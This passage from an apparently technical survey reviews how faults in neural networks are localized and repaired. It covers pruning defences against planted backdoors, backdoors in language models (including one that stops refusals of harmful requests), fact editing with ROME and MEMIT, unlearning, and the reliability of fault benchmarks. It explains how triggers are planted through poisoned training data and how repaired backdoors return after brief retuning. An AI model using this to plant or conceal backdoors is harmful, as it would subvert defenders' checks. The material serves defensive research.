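To decide between the two views, a researcher could repair the same failures by patching and by full retraining, with several seeds each, and test both on failures increasingly unlike the repair set. For the digits, these could be thicker fog, then blur, then foggy photographs of real handwriting. If the patch matches retraining across the whole class of failures, it has removed the class as well as retraining can. If its gains fade as the failures become less similar but retraining's gains last, it is a stopgap. The MNIST experiment comes closest to this test, but it used one kind of fog and had no retrained network.

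## Using backdoors as a test with a known cause

Researchers have no list of true causes against which to check localization tools for trained networks, but planted failures such as backdoors partly supply one. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that is trained into a network and activated by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. Researchers plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them with a class of their choice. The trained network behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

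The researcher therefore knows which training examples caused the failure, what triggers it and which answer it produces. A generalization set is easy to make, because the researcher can add the trigger to any image that the repair did not use. The share of such images that the model assigns to the attacker's class is the attack success rate, and accuracy on ordinary images shows the drawdown. But training determined which neurons carry the behaviour, so the researcher still has to infer them.

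A repair can succeed without bringing the rate to zero, because even a network with no backdoor assigns some triggered images to the attacker's class. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor did so for 0.6% to 0.9% of triggered images. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) expect about 10% from such a network, since one image in ten already belongs to that class, and accept any rate below 15%. Rates from papers with different counting rules are not comparable.

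CARE and SHARPEN use triggered images, real or reconstructed. The pruning defences in this section have only a small set of clean images, and must find the neurons responsible for the backdoor from how the network responds to them. In convolutional networks, the "neurons" they prune are whole filters.

### Pruning neurons that clean images leave quiet

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that triggered images activate neurons that stay quiet on clean ones. Their defence has four steps:

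1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by more than 4 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean images.

Pruning first removes neurons that contribute to neither clean classification nor the backdoor. It then removes neurons that serve only the backdoor, so attack success collapses while clean accuracy holds. After that, it starts to remove neurons that clean images need. Attack success collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer, so most of the pruned neurons were idle.

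Pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% on a face recognition network, from 77% to 13% on a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% on one that recognises traffic signs. The paper's results table gives slightly different starting rates, and the next table takes its other columns from there.

| Network and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after both |
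|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The remaining attack success rate for traffic signs looks worse than it is because that attack counts any wrong answer on a triggered sign as a success.

Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning alone can fail because training on clean images never changes a neuron that is off on all of them, like the dead neuron in the triangle network. This explanation doesn't fit the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Either some of its backdoor neurons were active on clean images, or fine-tuning changed later layers enough to block their effect.

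An attacker who expects pruning can make clean and backdoor behaviour depend on the same neurons. Backdoors with the same trigger and target class can therefore depend on different neurons in different networks, so there is no fixed set of correct neurons for checking a localization method.

### Pruning neurons that are easy to push

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to reduce accuracy on clean images as much as possible. This caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one, and most of the misclassified images were assigned to the attacker's class, although no trigger was present.

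Their method, ANP, gives each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

min over *m* of [α*L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ) ⊙ *w*, (1 + ξ) ⊙ *b*)].

Here *L* is the loss on clean images, *w* and *b* are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all the weights (or the bias) of a neuron by that neuron's factor. The changes δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4 and α to 0.2, and prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

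Suppose a neuron detects the trigger. On a clean image its weighted inputs add up to 1 and its bias is −1.2, so ReLU outputs 0. The worst perturbation multiplies the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6. The sum becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the neuron switches on without a trigger. With a mask of 0, the perturbation can restore the weights to only 0.4 of their original values, so the sum is 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32 and the neuron stays off. The neuron was already off on clean images, so masking it doesn't change the network's output on them, and the optimization removes it. Masking a neuron that clean images depend on would raise the first term, the loss on clean images.

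ANP needs little data because it learns few numbers. ResNet-18 has 4,810 of these neurons, compared with 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, ANP cut the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% while lowering accuracy by 1.47 points. With the same images, Fine-Pruning cut the average success rate to 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.00 points.

Sensitivity is still an imperfect guide. Networks without a backdoor also have sensitive neurons, and Wu and Wang suspect that ANP prunes some that have nothing to do with the attack. In one test, where the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, using more steps to search for the worst perturbation made the defence worse. With one step, ANP pruned 233 neurons and the attack success rate was 0.46%. With ten steps, it pruned 296 neurons and the rate was 31%. The extra steps made more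 neurons appear sensitive, and ANP could no longer pick out the ones that mattered for the backdoor.

With only ten clean images ANP breaks down, as Chai and Chen showed. The perturbed network's errors then spread evenly over the classes and no longer point to the attacker's. They instead mask individual weights, and search for a small change Δ to the input that acts like a trigger:

min over *m* of [α*L*(*x*; *m* ⊙ θ) + β max over Δ of *L*(*x* + Δ; *m* ⊙ θ) + γΣ|*m*|],

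where θ contains all the weights, each with its own mask, and the total size of Δ has a limit. The last term pushes masks towards zero. Because a mask can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, a weight that also serves clean images can be turned down without disappearing. Anyone who implements the method should follow this formula, because the printed algorithm has the sign of both updates reversed.

### Unlearning, then recovering

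*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, RNP, that deliberately damages the network to locate the backdoor. RNP changes all the weights to maximise the loss on clean images until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which leaves the backdoor largely intact. It then freezes the damaged weights and learns one mask per filter, between 0 and 1, that minimises the loss on the same images. Filters whose masks end up near 0 are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and RNP prunes them from the original network.

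Li, Lyu and colleagues explain that the recovering network has to reuse its backdoor filters for clean features. There may be a simpler reason. The damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's class, and a mask can only turn a filter down, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to turn down the filters that support that class. Both steps matter, because recovery alone did not lower attack success and unlearning alone ruined accuracy.

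They used 500 clean images to compare the methods on 12 attacks against CIFAR-10 and five against a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives averages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet subset: attack success | ImageNet subset: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 89.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 56.5% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 81.5% |
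| ANP | 14.3% | 90.6% | 18.4% | 72.9% |
| RNP | 5.0% | 92.2% | 8.9% | 85.9% |

ANP did worse here than in its own evaluation, mainly because the list includes harder attacks. One of them makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. It still succeeded 75% of the time after ANP, compared with 2% after RNP.

More clean data can make RNP work worse. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on two networks backdoored with triggers that cover the whole image, perhaps because RNP pruned filters that the networks also need to classify clean images. Li, Lyu and colleagues also report that RNP works less well when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data or less, and on compact networks such as EfficientNet.

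### Two defences, two lists of neurons

If the defences ANP and RNP had each found the backdoor neurons, they should have pruned the same ones. Against a backdoor triggered by a small patch, ANP pruned 94 neurons and RNP pruned 41, and both brought attack success below 1%. ANP therefore pruned at least 53 neurons that RNP did not need to remove. The counts don't show how many neurons both defences pruned, which would be more useful to know.

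The same method can prune different numbers of neurons in different experiments. Against the blended pattern, ANP pruned 233 neurons in Wu and Wang's experiment and 42 in the one by Li, Lyu and colleagues, but the remaining attack success rate was about 0.5% in both. Both experiments used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images, but each group trained its own network and may have used different settings.

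A researcher who knows the trigger can test each filter directly. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from networks with six kinds of backdoor. They measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images, with the loss on triggered images computed against the attacker's class. Some filters mattered only to the backdoor, some only to clean images, and some to both. These last "hybrid" filters are like the polysemantic neurons in language models.

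Li, Jiang and Yi assume that the two jobs use separate weights inside a hybrid filter. If so, masking weights could separate the jobs where pruning filters can't. The one-at-a-time test can't confirm this assumption because it works on whole filters. It also misses filters that can substitute for one another.

### What a low attack success rate leaves open

Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and an output of 1 adds 8 to the score for the attacker's class. On a triggered photograph, the correct class scores 5 and the attacker's class would score 0 without this neuron. The table shows three repairs that stop the attack.

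| Repair | Attacker's class v. correct class | Effect on clean images | Does a trigger signal remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 v. 5 | none | yes |
| Set the detector's incoming weights to 0 | 0 v. 5 | none | no |
| Set its weight to the attacker's output to 0 | 0 v. 5 | none | yes |
| Lower the attacker's output by 4 on every input | 4 v. 5 | errors on genuine members of that class that win by less than 4 | yes |

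The first repair removes the mechanism, the second cuts one route from the mechanism to the output, and the third only suppresses the result. Accuracy on the attacker's class can reveal the third, but attack success and accuracy together can't distinguish the first two.

Further training on triggered images labelled with the attacker's class would affect the two repairs differently. After the second repair, the formula from the Arachne example gives the missing weight a gradient of 1 × (0.007 − 1) on such an image. This is almost as large as it can be in magnitude, so the backdoor would come back quickly. After the first repair, a ReLU detector with a negative bias is off on every input and gets no gradient, so the network would have to build a new detector.

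### Whether the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call retuning. They repaired backdoored networks with existing defences, then trained the repaired networks for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A network that never had a backdoor is a good control because it barely learns one from so few examples. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, averaged over four kinds of backdoor.

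| Network | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired by ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired by FST, a form of fine-tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired by BTI, which reconstructs the trigger | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuned on real triggered images with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |

After ANP pruned these neurons, attack success fell to almost nothing, so they passed the removal test. But the network relearned the backdoor far faster than the control learned it, so part of the mechanism, or something close to it, must have survived. If retuning can also change pruned neurons, some of them may have become active again. A stricter test would hold them at zero during retuning.

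The last row shows that lasting removal is possible for someone who has the trigger. Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one. For the ordinary defences, attack success rose above 20% when more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. For the network repaired with real triggered images, it didn't rise above 20% until that share passed 80%. The ordinary defences therefore seem to leave the network too close to the backdoored one. Min and colleagues' own method, PAM, moves the network further away by computing its updates from a network moved part of the way back towards the backdoored one. Attack success after retuning averaged 4.6% with PAM.

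Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retuning test on ANP and two other defences and found that attack success still rose above 80% in most cases. They call genuine removal of backdoors an unresolved challenge. They argue that PAM, which uses triggers reconstructed by BTI, inherits BTI's limits, and they propose a method with which, they report, attack success stays low after retuning.

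Retuning includes a few poisoned images, so it doesn't show what happens when an owner continues training on clean data alone. Fine-Pruning provides the closest evidence. Training its pruned networks on clean images left attack success at zero on faces and lowered it further on the other two tasks, from 13% to 2% and from 35% to 29%. This evidence covers three networks and a few minutes of training. Min and colleagues did not include Fine-Pruning or RNP in their retuning experiments.

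### Language models

Attention heads are the parts of language models most often suspected of carrying backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making one head in a critical layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attend equally to every word lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pruning only as a causal test, silencing heads whose attention shifts abnormally in a backdoored model. On film reviews, silencing the most influential type of head raised accuracy on triggered texts by 22%, so other parts of the model account for much of the effect.

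The best way to choose which heads to prune seems to depend on the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways of choosing heads without knowing the trigger. Ranking heads by gradient worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two other strategies, one based on reinforcement learning and one on Bayesian uncertainty, did better when it was a writing style.

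DECNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), targets feed-forward neurons. It changes all three weight matrices of each feed-forward block, and leaving out any one weakened the defence. When its main setting was too aggressive, it also suppressed neurons that the model needs for reasoning and following instructions.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tests whether language-model backdoors are localized by pruning models and checking whether the backdoor fails before general ability does. For a backdoor that stops a model refusing harmful requests, removing half the attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper takes the larger relative drop in attack success as support for a localized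 backdoor.

The gap shrinks when MMLU accuracy is measured against guessing, which scores 0.25 because the questions have four options. The pruned models scored about 0.44, down from roughly 0.59 before pruning, so they kept a little over half of their advantage over guessing. Removing half the heads also left about half of the attack success. Only the feed-forward result, with a third left, shows a clear difference.

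A second backdoor, which changes the sentiment of the model's answers, survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. Pruning revealed no small set of heads or layers responsible for this backdoor, even though the experimenters knew exactly what had caused the failure.

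## Asking whether the located part is the right place to repair

Language models learn facts in training, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact costs far too much, so researchers have tried to find where the model stores the fact and rewrite it there. Most repair tools assume that the part a localizer finds is the part to change, and these experiments became the best-known test of that assumption.

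### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally, and record every internal state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" at the input, so that the model loses the answer.
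3. Keep the noise, but put back the recorded state at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word), and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that state is

P("Seattle" | noise, state restored) − P("Seattle" | noise).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.40 (a made-up figure), the effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

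Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

A state contains the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so restoring it shows that the information has arrived there but not which layer supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the tracing with the feed-forward blocks frozen at their outputs on the noisy input. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring those in higher layers had about the same effect as before. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact.

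### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this conclusion. In a feed-forward block, one weight matrix produces the neurons' activations and a second matrix, *W*, turns them into the block's output. ROME treats the activations *k* at the last token of the subject as a key and the output as the value stored under it. It searches for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes *W* to

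*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The matrix *C* records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. For example, a block might have two neurons, one output and *W* = (1, 0), so that the key *k* = (1, 1) gives 1 when it should give 3. If the first neuron has four times the average squared activation of the second, and the two are unrelated, then *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = 2/1.25 = 1.6. The new weights are (1.4, 1.6), which give 3. On text that activates only the first neuron, the output rises from 1 to 1.4. Without *C* it would have risen to 2, so *C* shifts the change towards neurons that are less active on other text.

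To test ROME, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer did about as well on the edited facts, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

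*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested its editing method, ROME, at every layer. Edits generalized best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results, and the paper took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. But it also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which would make the exact layer unimportant.

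ROME breaks down over many successive edits, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it began to degrade at 32 edits to GPT-J. Their method, MEMIT, uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 and spreads the change over them. The first of the six layers supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts the closest fit by least squares and can therefore store many facts at once.

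After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model ranked the new answer as more likely than the true one for 98.9% of the edited facts, and the true answer as more likely for 73.7% of similar subjects. ROME scored about 50% on both measures, the level expected by chance, which suggests that the model no longer held either answer.

### Hase and colleagues' test

ROME and MEMIT choose their layers from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for a particular fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, taken from CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Many of these facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

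They edited each fact at nine layers, ranging from the first to the last, and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. They then fitted regressions to predict this score from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects tended to be slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

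This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts avoid this problem, since the layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but tracing still explained just 2.4 percentage points more.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks and methods, in case replacing a fact was the wrong comparison. For each task, the table shows the method for which tracing helped most.

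| Task | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fact with a false one | fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Make the model give the answer it gave under noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the fact | fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the fact | fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Make the model give the right answer despite the noise | fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

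The last task, Fact Forcing, copies the conditions of causal tracing and has no practical use. It had the strongest link, but tracing still added only 3.2 points.

These experiments used models from before 2023, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. The result also concerns only the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues say tracing showed that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME works better on average when it edits there.

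### What tracing measures

The link in Fact Forcing suggests that noise is part of the explanation. Tracing measures which states help a model recover from a scrambled input, a condition that ordinary prompts never create. Interventions that hold a neuron at an unnatural value have the same weakness.

The method also usually restores several neighbouring layers at once, and the number of layers affects where the peak appears. With a window of ten, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage regardless of what the model stores there. Hase and colleagues found that smaller windows moved the peaks towards the first and last layers. Their conclusion about editing held with windows of five and ten, but anyone who uses a tracing peak to locate a fact should check whether the peak stays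 in place when the window size changes.

### Where a fact sits and where to change it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what another layer contributes. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the last layers use that total to produce the answer. Suppose layer 16 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" for two places in that city, the Space Needle and Pike Place Market, and no other layer adds anything. Tracing would correctly identify layer 16 as the source.

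Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME's formula also applies part of each change to other subjects with similar keys. If the keys have the same length and *C* has no effect, that part is the cosine of the angle between them. By layer 16, the model may represent the Space Needle and another place mainly as Seattle landmarks, with a cosine of 0.9, so 90% of the change would also apply to the other place. At layer 6, it may still represent them as different names, with a cosine of 0.1, so only 10% would.

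| Edit | Space Needle: Paris v. Seattle | Pike Place Market: Paris v. Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 v. 4 | 0 v. 4 |
| Layer 16: replace 4 for Seattle with 4 for Paris | 4 v. 0 | 3.6 v. 0.4 |
| Layer 6: add 6 for Paris | 6 v. 4 | 0.6 v. 4 |

Editing layer 16 changes the weights that hold the fact, but the model then also places the market in Paris. Editing layer 6 changes weights unrelated to the fact, and the model gets both answers right. However, layer 16 still adds 4 to "Seattle", so the old answer will return if later training weakens the new contribution from 6 to below 4.

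Researchers can use a localizer to answer two different questions: what produced the failure, and where a change works best. They can test the first by silencing or restoring the suspected part. To test the second, they have to make the best repair they can at several places and compare generalization, drawdown and how long each repair lasts. Causal tracing provides evidence only about where a model's answer comes from, but Meng and colleagues used it to choose where to edit.

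Some researchers now skip the tracing step. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments in language models, applies ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit.

### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

If repairs in many places would work, a successful repair is weak evidence that the fault was in the repaired part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They located "truthfulness" by choosing the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted the outputs of those heads towards the average for true answers. The model became more truthful, and the same kind of shift at 16 random heads worked much less well.

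This evidence may not show that the located heads are the best place to edit. The method used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to compute the shift, so it may simply compute poor shifts for other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used fine-tuning to find the best edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the located ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without restrictions on the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

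A comparison with random parts therefore depends on the quality of the edit. In Arachne's random-weight baseline, for example, a better search might have repaired more errors with random weights too. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that edits to language models became less successful, to varying degrees, when random neurons replaced the located ones. It used the same editing procedure throughout, so the result shows that the located neurons suit that procedure, but it doesn't rule out that other neurons could hold the new fact.

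### When the old fact has to go

Some repairs need to remove the old information, not just override it. If a model has memorised someone's phone number, the model's owner wants to remove the number from the weights. Methods for this are called unlearning, and the location of the old information should matter more for them than for overrides.

Researchers can't test whether a method repairs the right part of a model without knowing where the information is stored. If they used an attribution method to define the true location, they would only measure whether two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, instead decided in advance where a model would store the information. They continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and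 let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. An unlearning method then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

Existing unlearning methods suppressed the planted details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it removed the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks. This is the clearest evidence that the right location can make a repair last. But the planted details may be easier to separate than facts from ordinary training, which can affect any weight, and engineers have no map of which weights to change in a real model.

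*LACUNA* also cites work showing that success at unlearning does not depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests why results might differ between tasks. It reports that factual knowledge sits mainly in feed-forward blocks and stays there during further training, so localization can help to unlearn it. Skills that depend on attention, such as continuing a repeated pattern, move to other parts of the network as the weights change, so a location measured before the repair is out of date before the repair ends.

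A model can also lose earlier edits as new ones are made. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse and it lost earlier edits, though only about a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

### Agents that repair ordinary programs

In ordinary software, a failure usually comes from a faulty line that somebody wrote, and the repair is to correct that line. Fault localization should therefore help most there. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Finding to Fixing* with coding agents, which are language models that search a program, edit it and run its tests without help.

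In one study, agents tried to repair 500 Python problems and 854 Java bugs, with and without a list of suspicious locations from one of six recent localization tools. Testing three language models with three tools on each set of bugs gave 18 comparisons. With the list, the share of bugs repaired fell in 17 comparisons, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. The tools did not help, but they probably did little harm, since none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

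Even without a list from a localization tool, the agents opened a file that needed changing in 89% to 99% of runs. With a list, they reached such a file up to two steps sooner and processed less text during repair in 16 of the 18 comparisons. But when Shi and colleagues also counted the text that the localization tools processed, the total was higher with a list in 13 of the 18.

One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then received perfect information taken from the known fixes. "Cause" describes why the program fails, without a location or repair instructions. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired.

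| Information given | Python problems | Same, with location clues removed from the bug report | Problems with images | Larger repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Correct file | 74.2 | 72.4 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Correct function or other named part | 76.2 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Cause | 77.8 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| Named part and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 52.9 |

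Even a perfect location added at most 4.6 points. A description of the cause added more in three of the four columns, but a language model wrote the descriptions after seeing the correct fix and may have revealed part of it. Shi and colleagues also ran each case only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

Even in these programs, a bug could often be repaired in more than one place. When a model fixed the same bug in at least two runs, the successful patches changed different lines in 39% of the Python cases and 45% of the Java cases.

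## Measuring the tools on real and injected faults

Shi and colleagues could test how useful a perfect fault location is because every bug in their collection had already been fixed. Scoring a localizer also requires a set of failing systems whose faults are already known. Such systems are hard to get for neural networks, and where the faults come from affects what a high score means.

### Scoring a list of suspects

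The usual score for a ranked list is top-*n*, the share of cases in which a faulty part appears among the first *n*. Deepmufl's result of 53 out of 109 faults is a top-1 score. A top-*n* score means little without the number of candidates, since a guess is much more likely to be right in a two-layer network than among the 30 or so blocks of a language model.

DeepFD, UMLAUT and similar tools return a short, unranked list of suspected mistakes. Researchers score the list by its recall, the share of the known mistakes it contains, and its precision, the share of its entries that are known mistakes.

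One of the programs in the comparison by Humbatova and colleagues has four known mistakes: the learning rate, the number of epochs, the loss function and an activation function. DeepFD listed the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of epochs, so its recall is 2/4 = 0.5 and its precision is 2/3 = 0.67. The researchers combine the two numbers into

*F*₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall),

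which is 0.51 here. It treats recall as three times as important as precision, because they consider a missed fault worse than a false lead.

### Where known faults come from

| Source | What the researcher knows | What the researcher doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bug from Stack Overflow or GitHub | a change that solved the programmer's problem | whether other changes would have solved it too |
| Mutant of the training program | the setting that the tool changed | which weights came out differently as a result |
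| Training stopped early, as in Arachne's first evaluation | that training was too short | which weights needed more of it |
| Backdoor | the poisoned examples and the trigger | which neurons carry the behaviour |
| Altered weight | the weight and its old value | nothing about the fault itself |

Altered weights are the only faults with an exact location inside a trained network. Real bugs and mutants are located in the training program, and the independent comparisons of tools have used these faults.

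### How real the real faults are

Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026; first released December 2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked whether the faults in published collections of real faults are in fact real. Their literature search found 16 papers with real faults, but only five usable benchmarks. They excluded the collections behind DeepDiagnosis and NeuraLint because neither included both the faulty and the corrected code.

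The five benchmarks held 490 faults. The researchers set aside 185 of them, including "how to" questions, dead links, duplicates, and pairs in which the faulty and corrected programs were the same. They checked the other 305 against four conditions, and give an example of how a benchmark can break each one:

1. The faulty program must match the code in its source. One programmer's network had 9 outputs, but the benchmark's version has 3,557 and a different loss function.
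2. The fix must match the source. One programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting this typo raised accuracy from 10% to 95%. The benchmark's fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size.
3. The training data must be the data that the source mentions. For a network that predicts toxicity, the benchmark took some target values that the programmer had posted to illustrate the problem, arranged them in eight columns, and used them as the whole dataset.
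4. The training data must be realistic. One program for "MNIST" trains on 20,000 rows that are either all ones or all zeros.

| Benchmark | Faults checked | Faulty program and fix both match | Realistic data | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 13 | 29 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 48 | 47 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 44 | 23 | 1 |
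| Total | 305 | 127 | 130 | 47 (15.4%) |

SFData lowers the overall percentage. It consists of faults caused by mismatched array shapes, which crash a program whatever the data, so its creators had little reason to find the original datasets. Without SFData, 46 of 163 faults (28%) meet all four conditions.

The other mismatches are more worrying because they can change what is wrong with the program. In some DeepLocalize faults, the faulty version trains for fewer epochs or on less data than the programmer's version did, which adds a second reason for poor performance. Some DeepFD faults cut the training data by 20% and restore it in the corrected version, so the "fix" includes extra data that nobody had suggested. About a third of the 17 DeepLocalize fixes that did not match appear nowhere in the source.

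Some of this is hard to avoid, because 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, where people often post incomplete code and no data, and the people compiling the benchmarks had to fill the gaps. Jahangirova and colleagues describe the result as not very different from writing mutants by hand. They also point out that four of the five benchmarks come from researchers who needed one to evaluate their own work and may have unconsciously favoured faults that suit it.

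They then tried to reproduce the faults, and dropped the two data conditions for SFData, which left 90. They ran each faulty and each corrected program 20 times. A crash counted as reproduced only if every faulty run crashed and no corrected run did. Poor performance counted only if the worst corrected run was at least as good as the best faulty run and the improvement was statistically significant. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults (54%), and 46 of these behaved the same way in all 20 runs. Outdated software prevented them from reproducing 19 others, and in nine Defects4ML cases the fix made no significant difference.

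Of the 46 stable faults, 29 are shape mismatches from SFData. That leaves 17 from the other four benchmarks, which is very few for comparing tools.

### Mutants as a substitute

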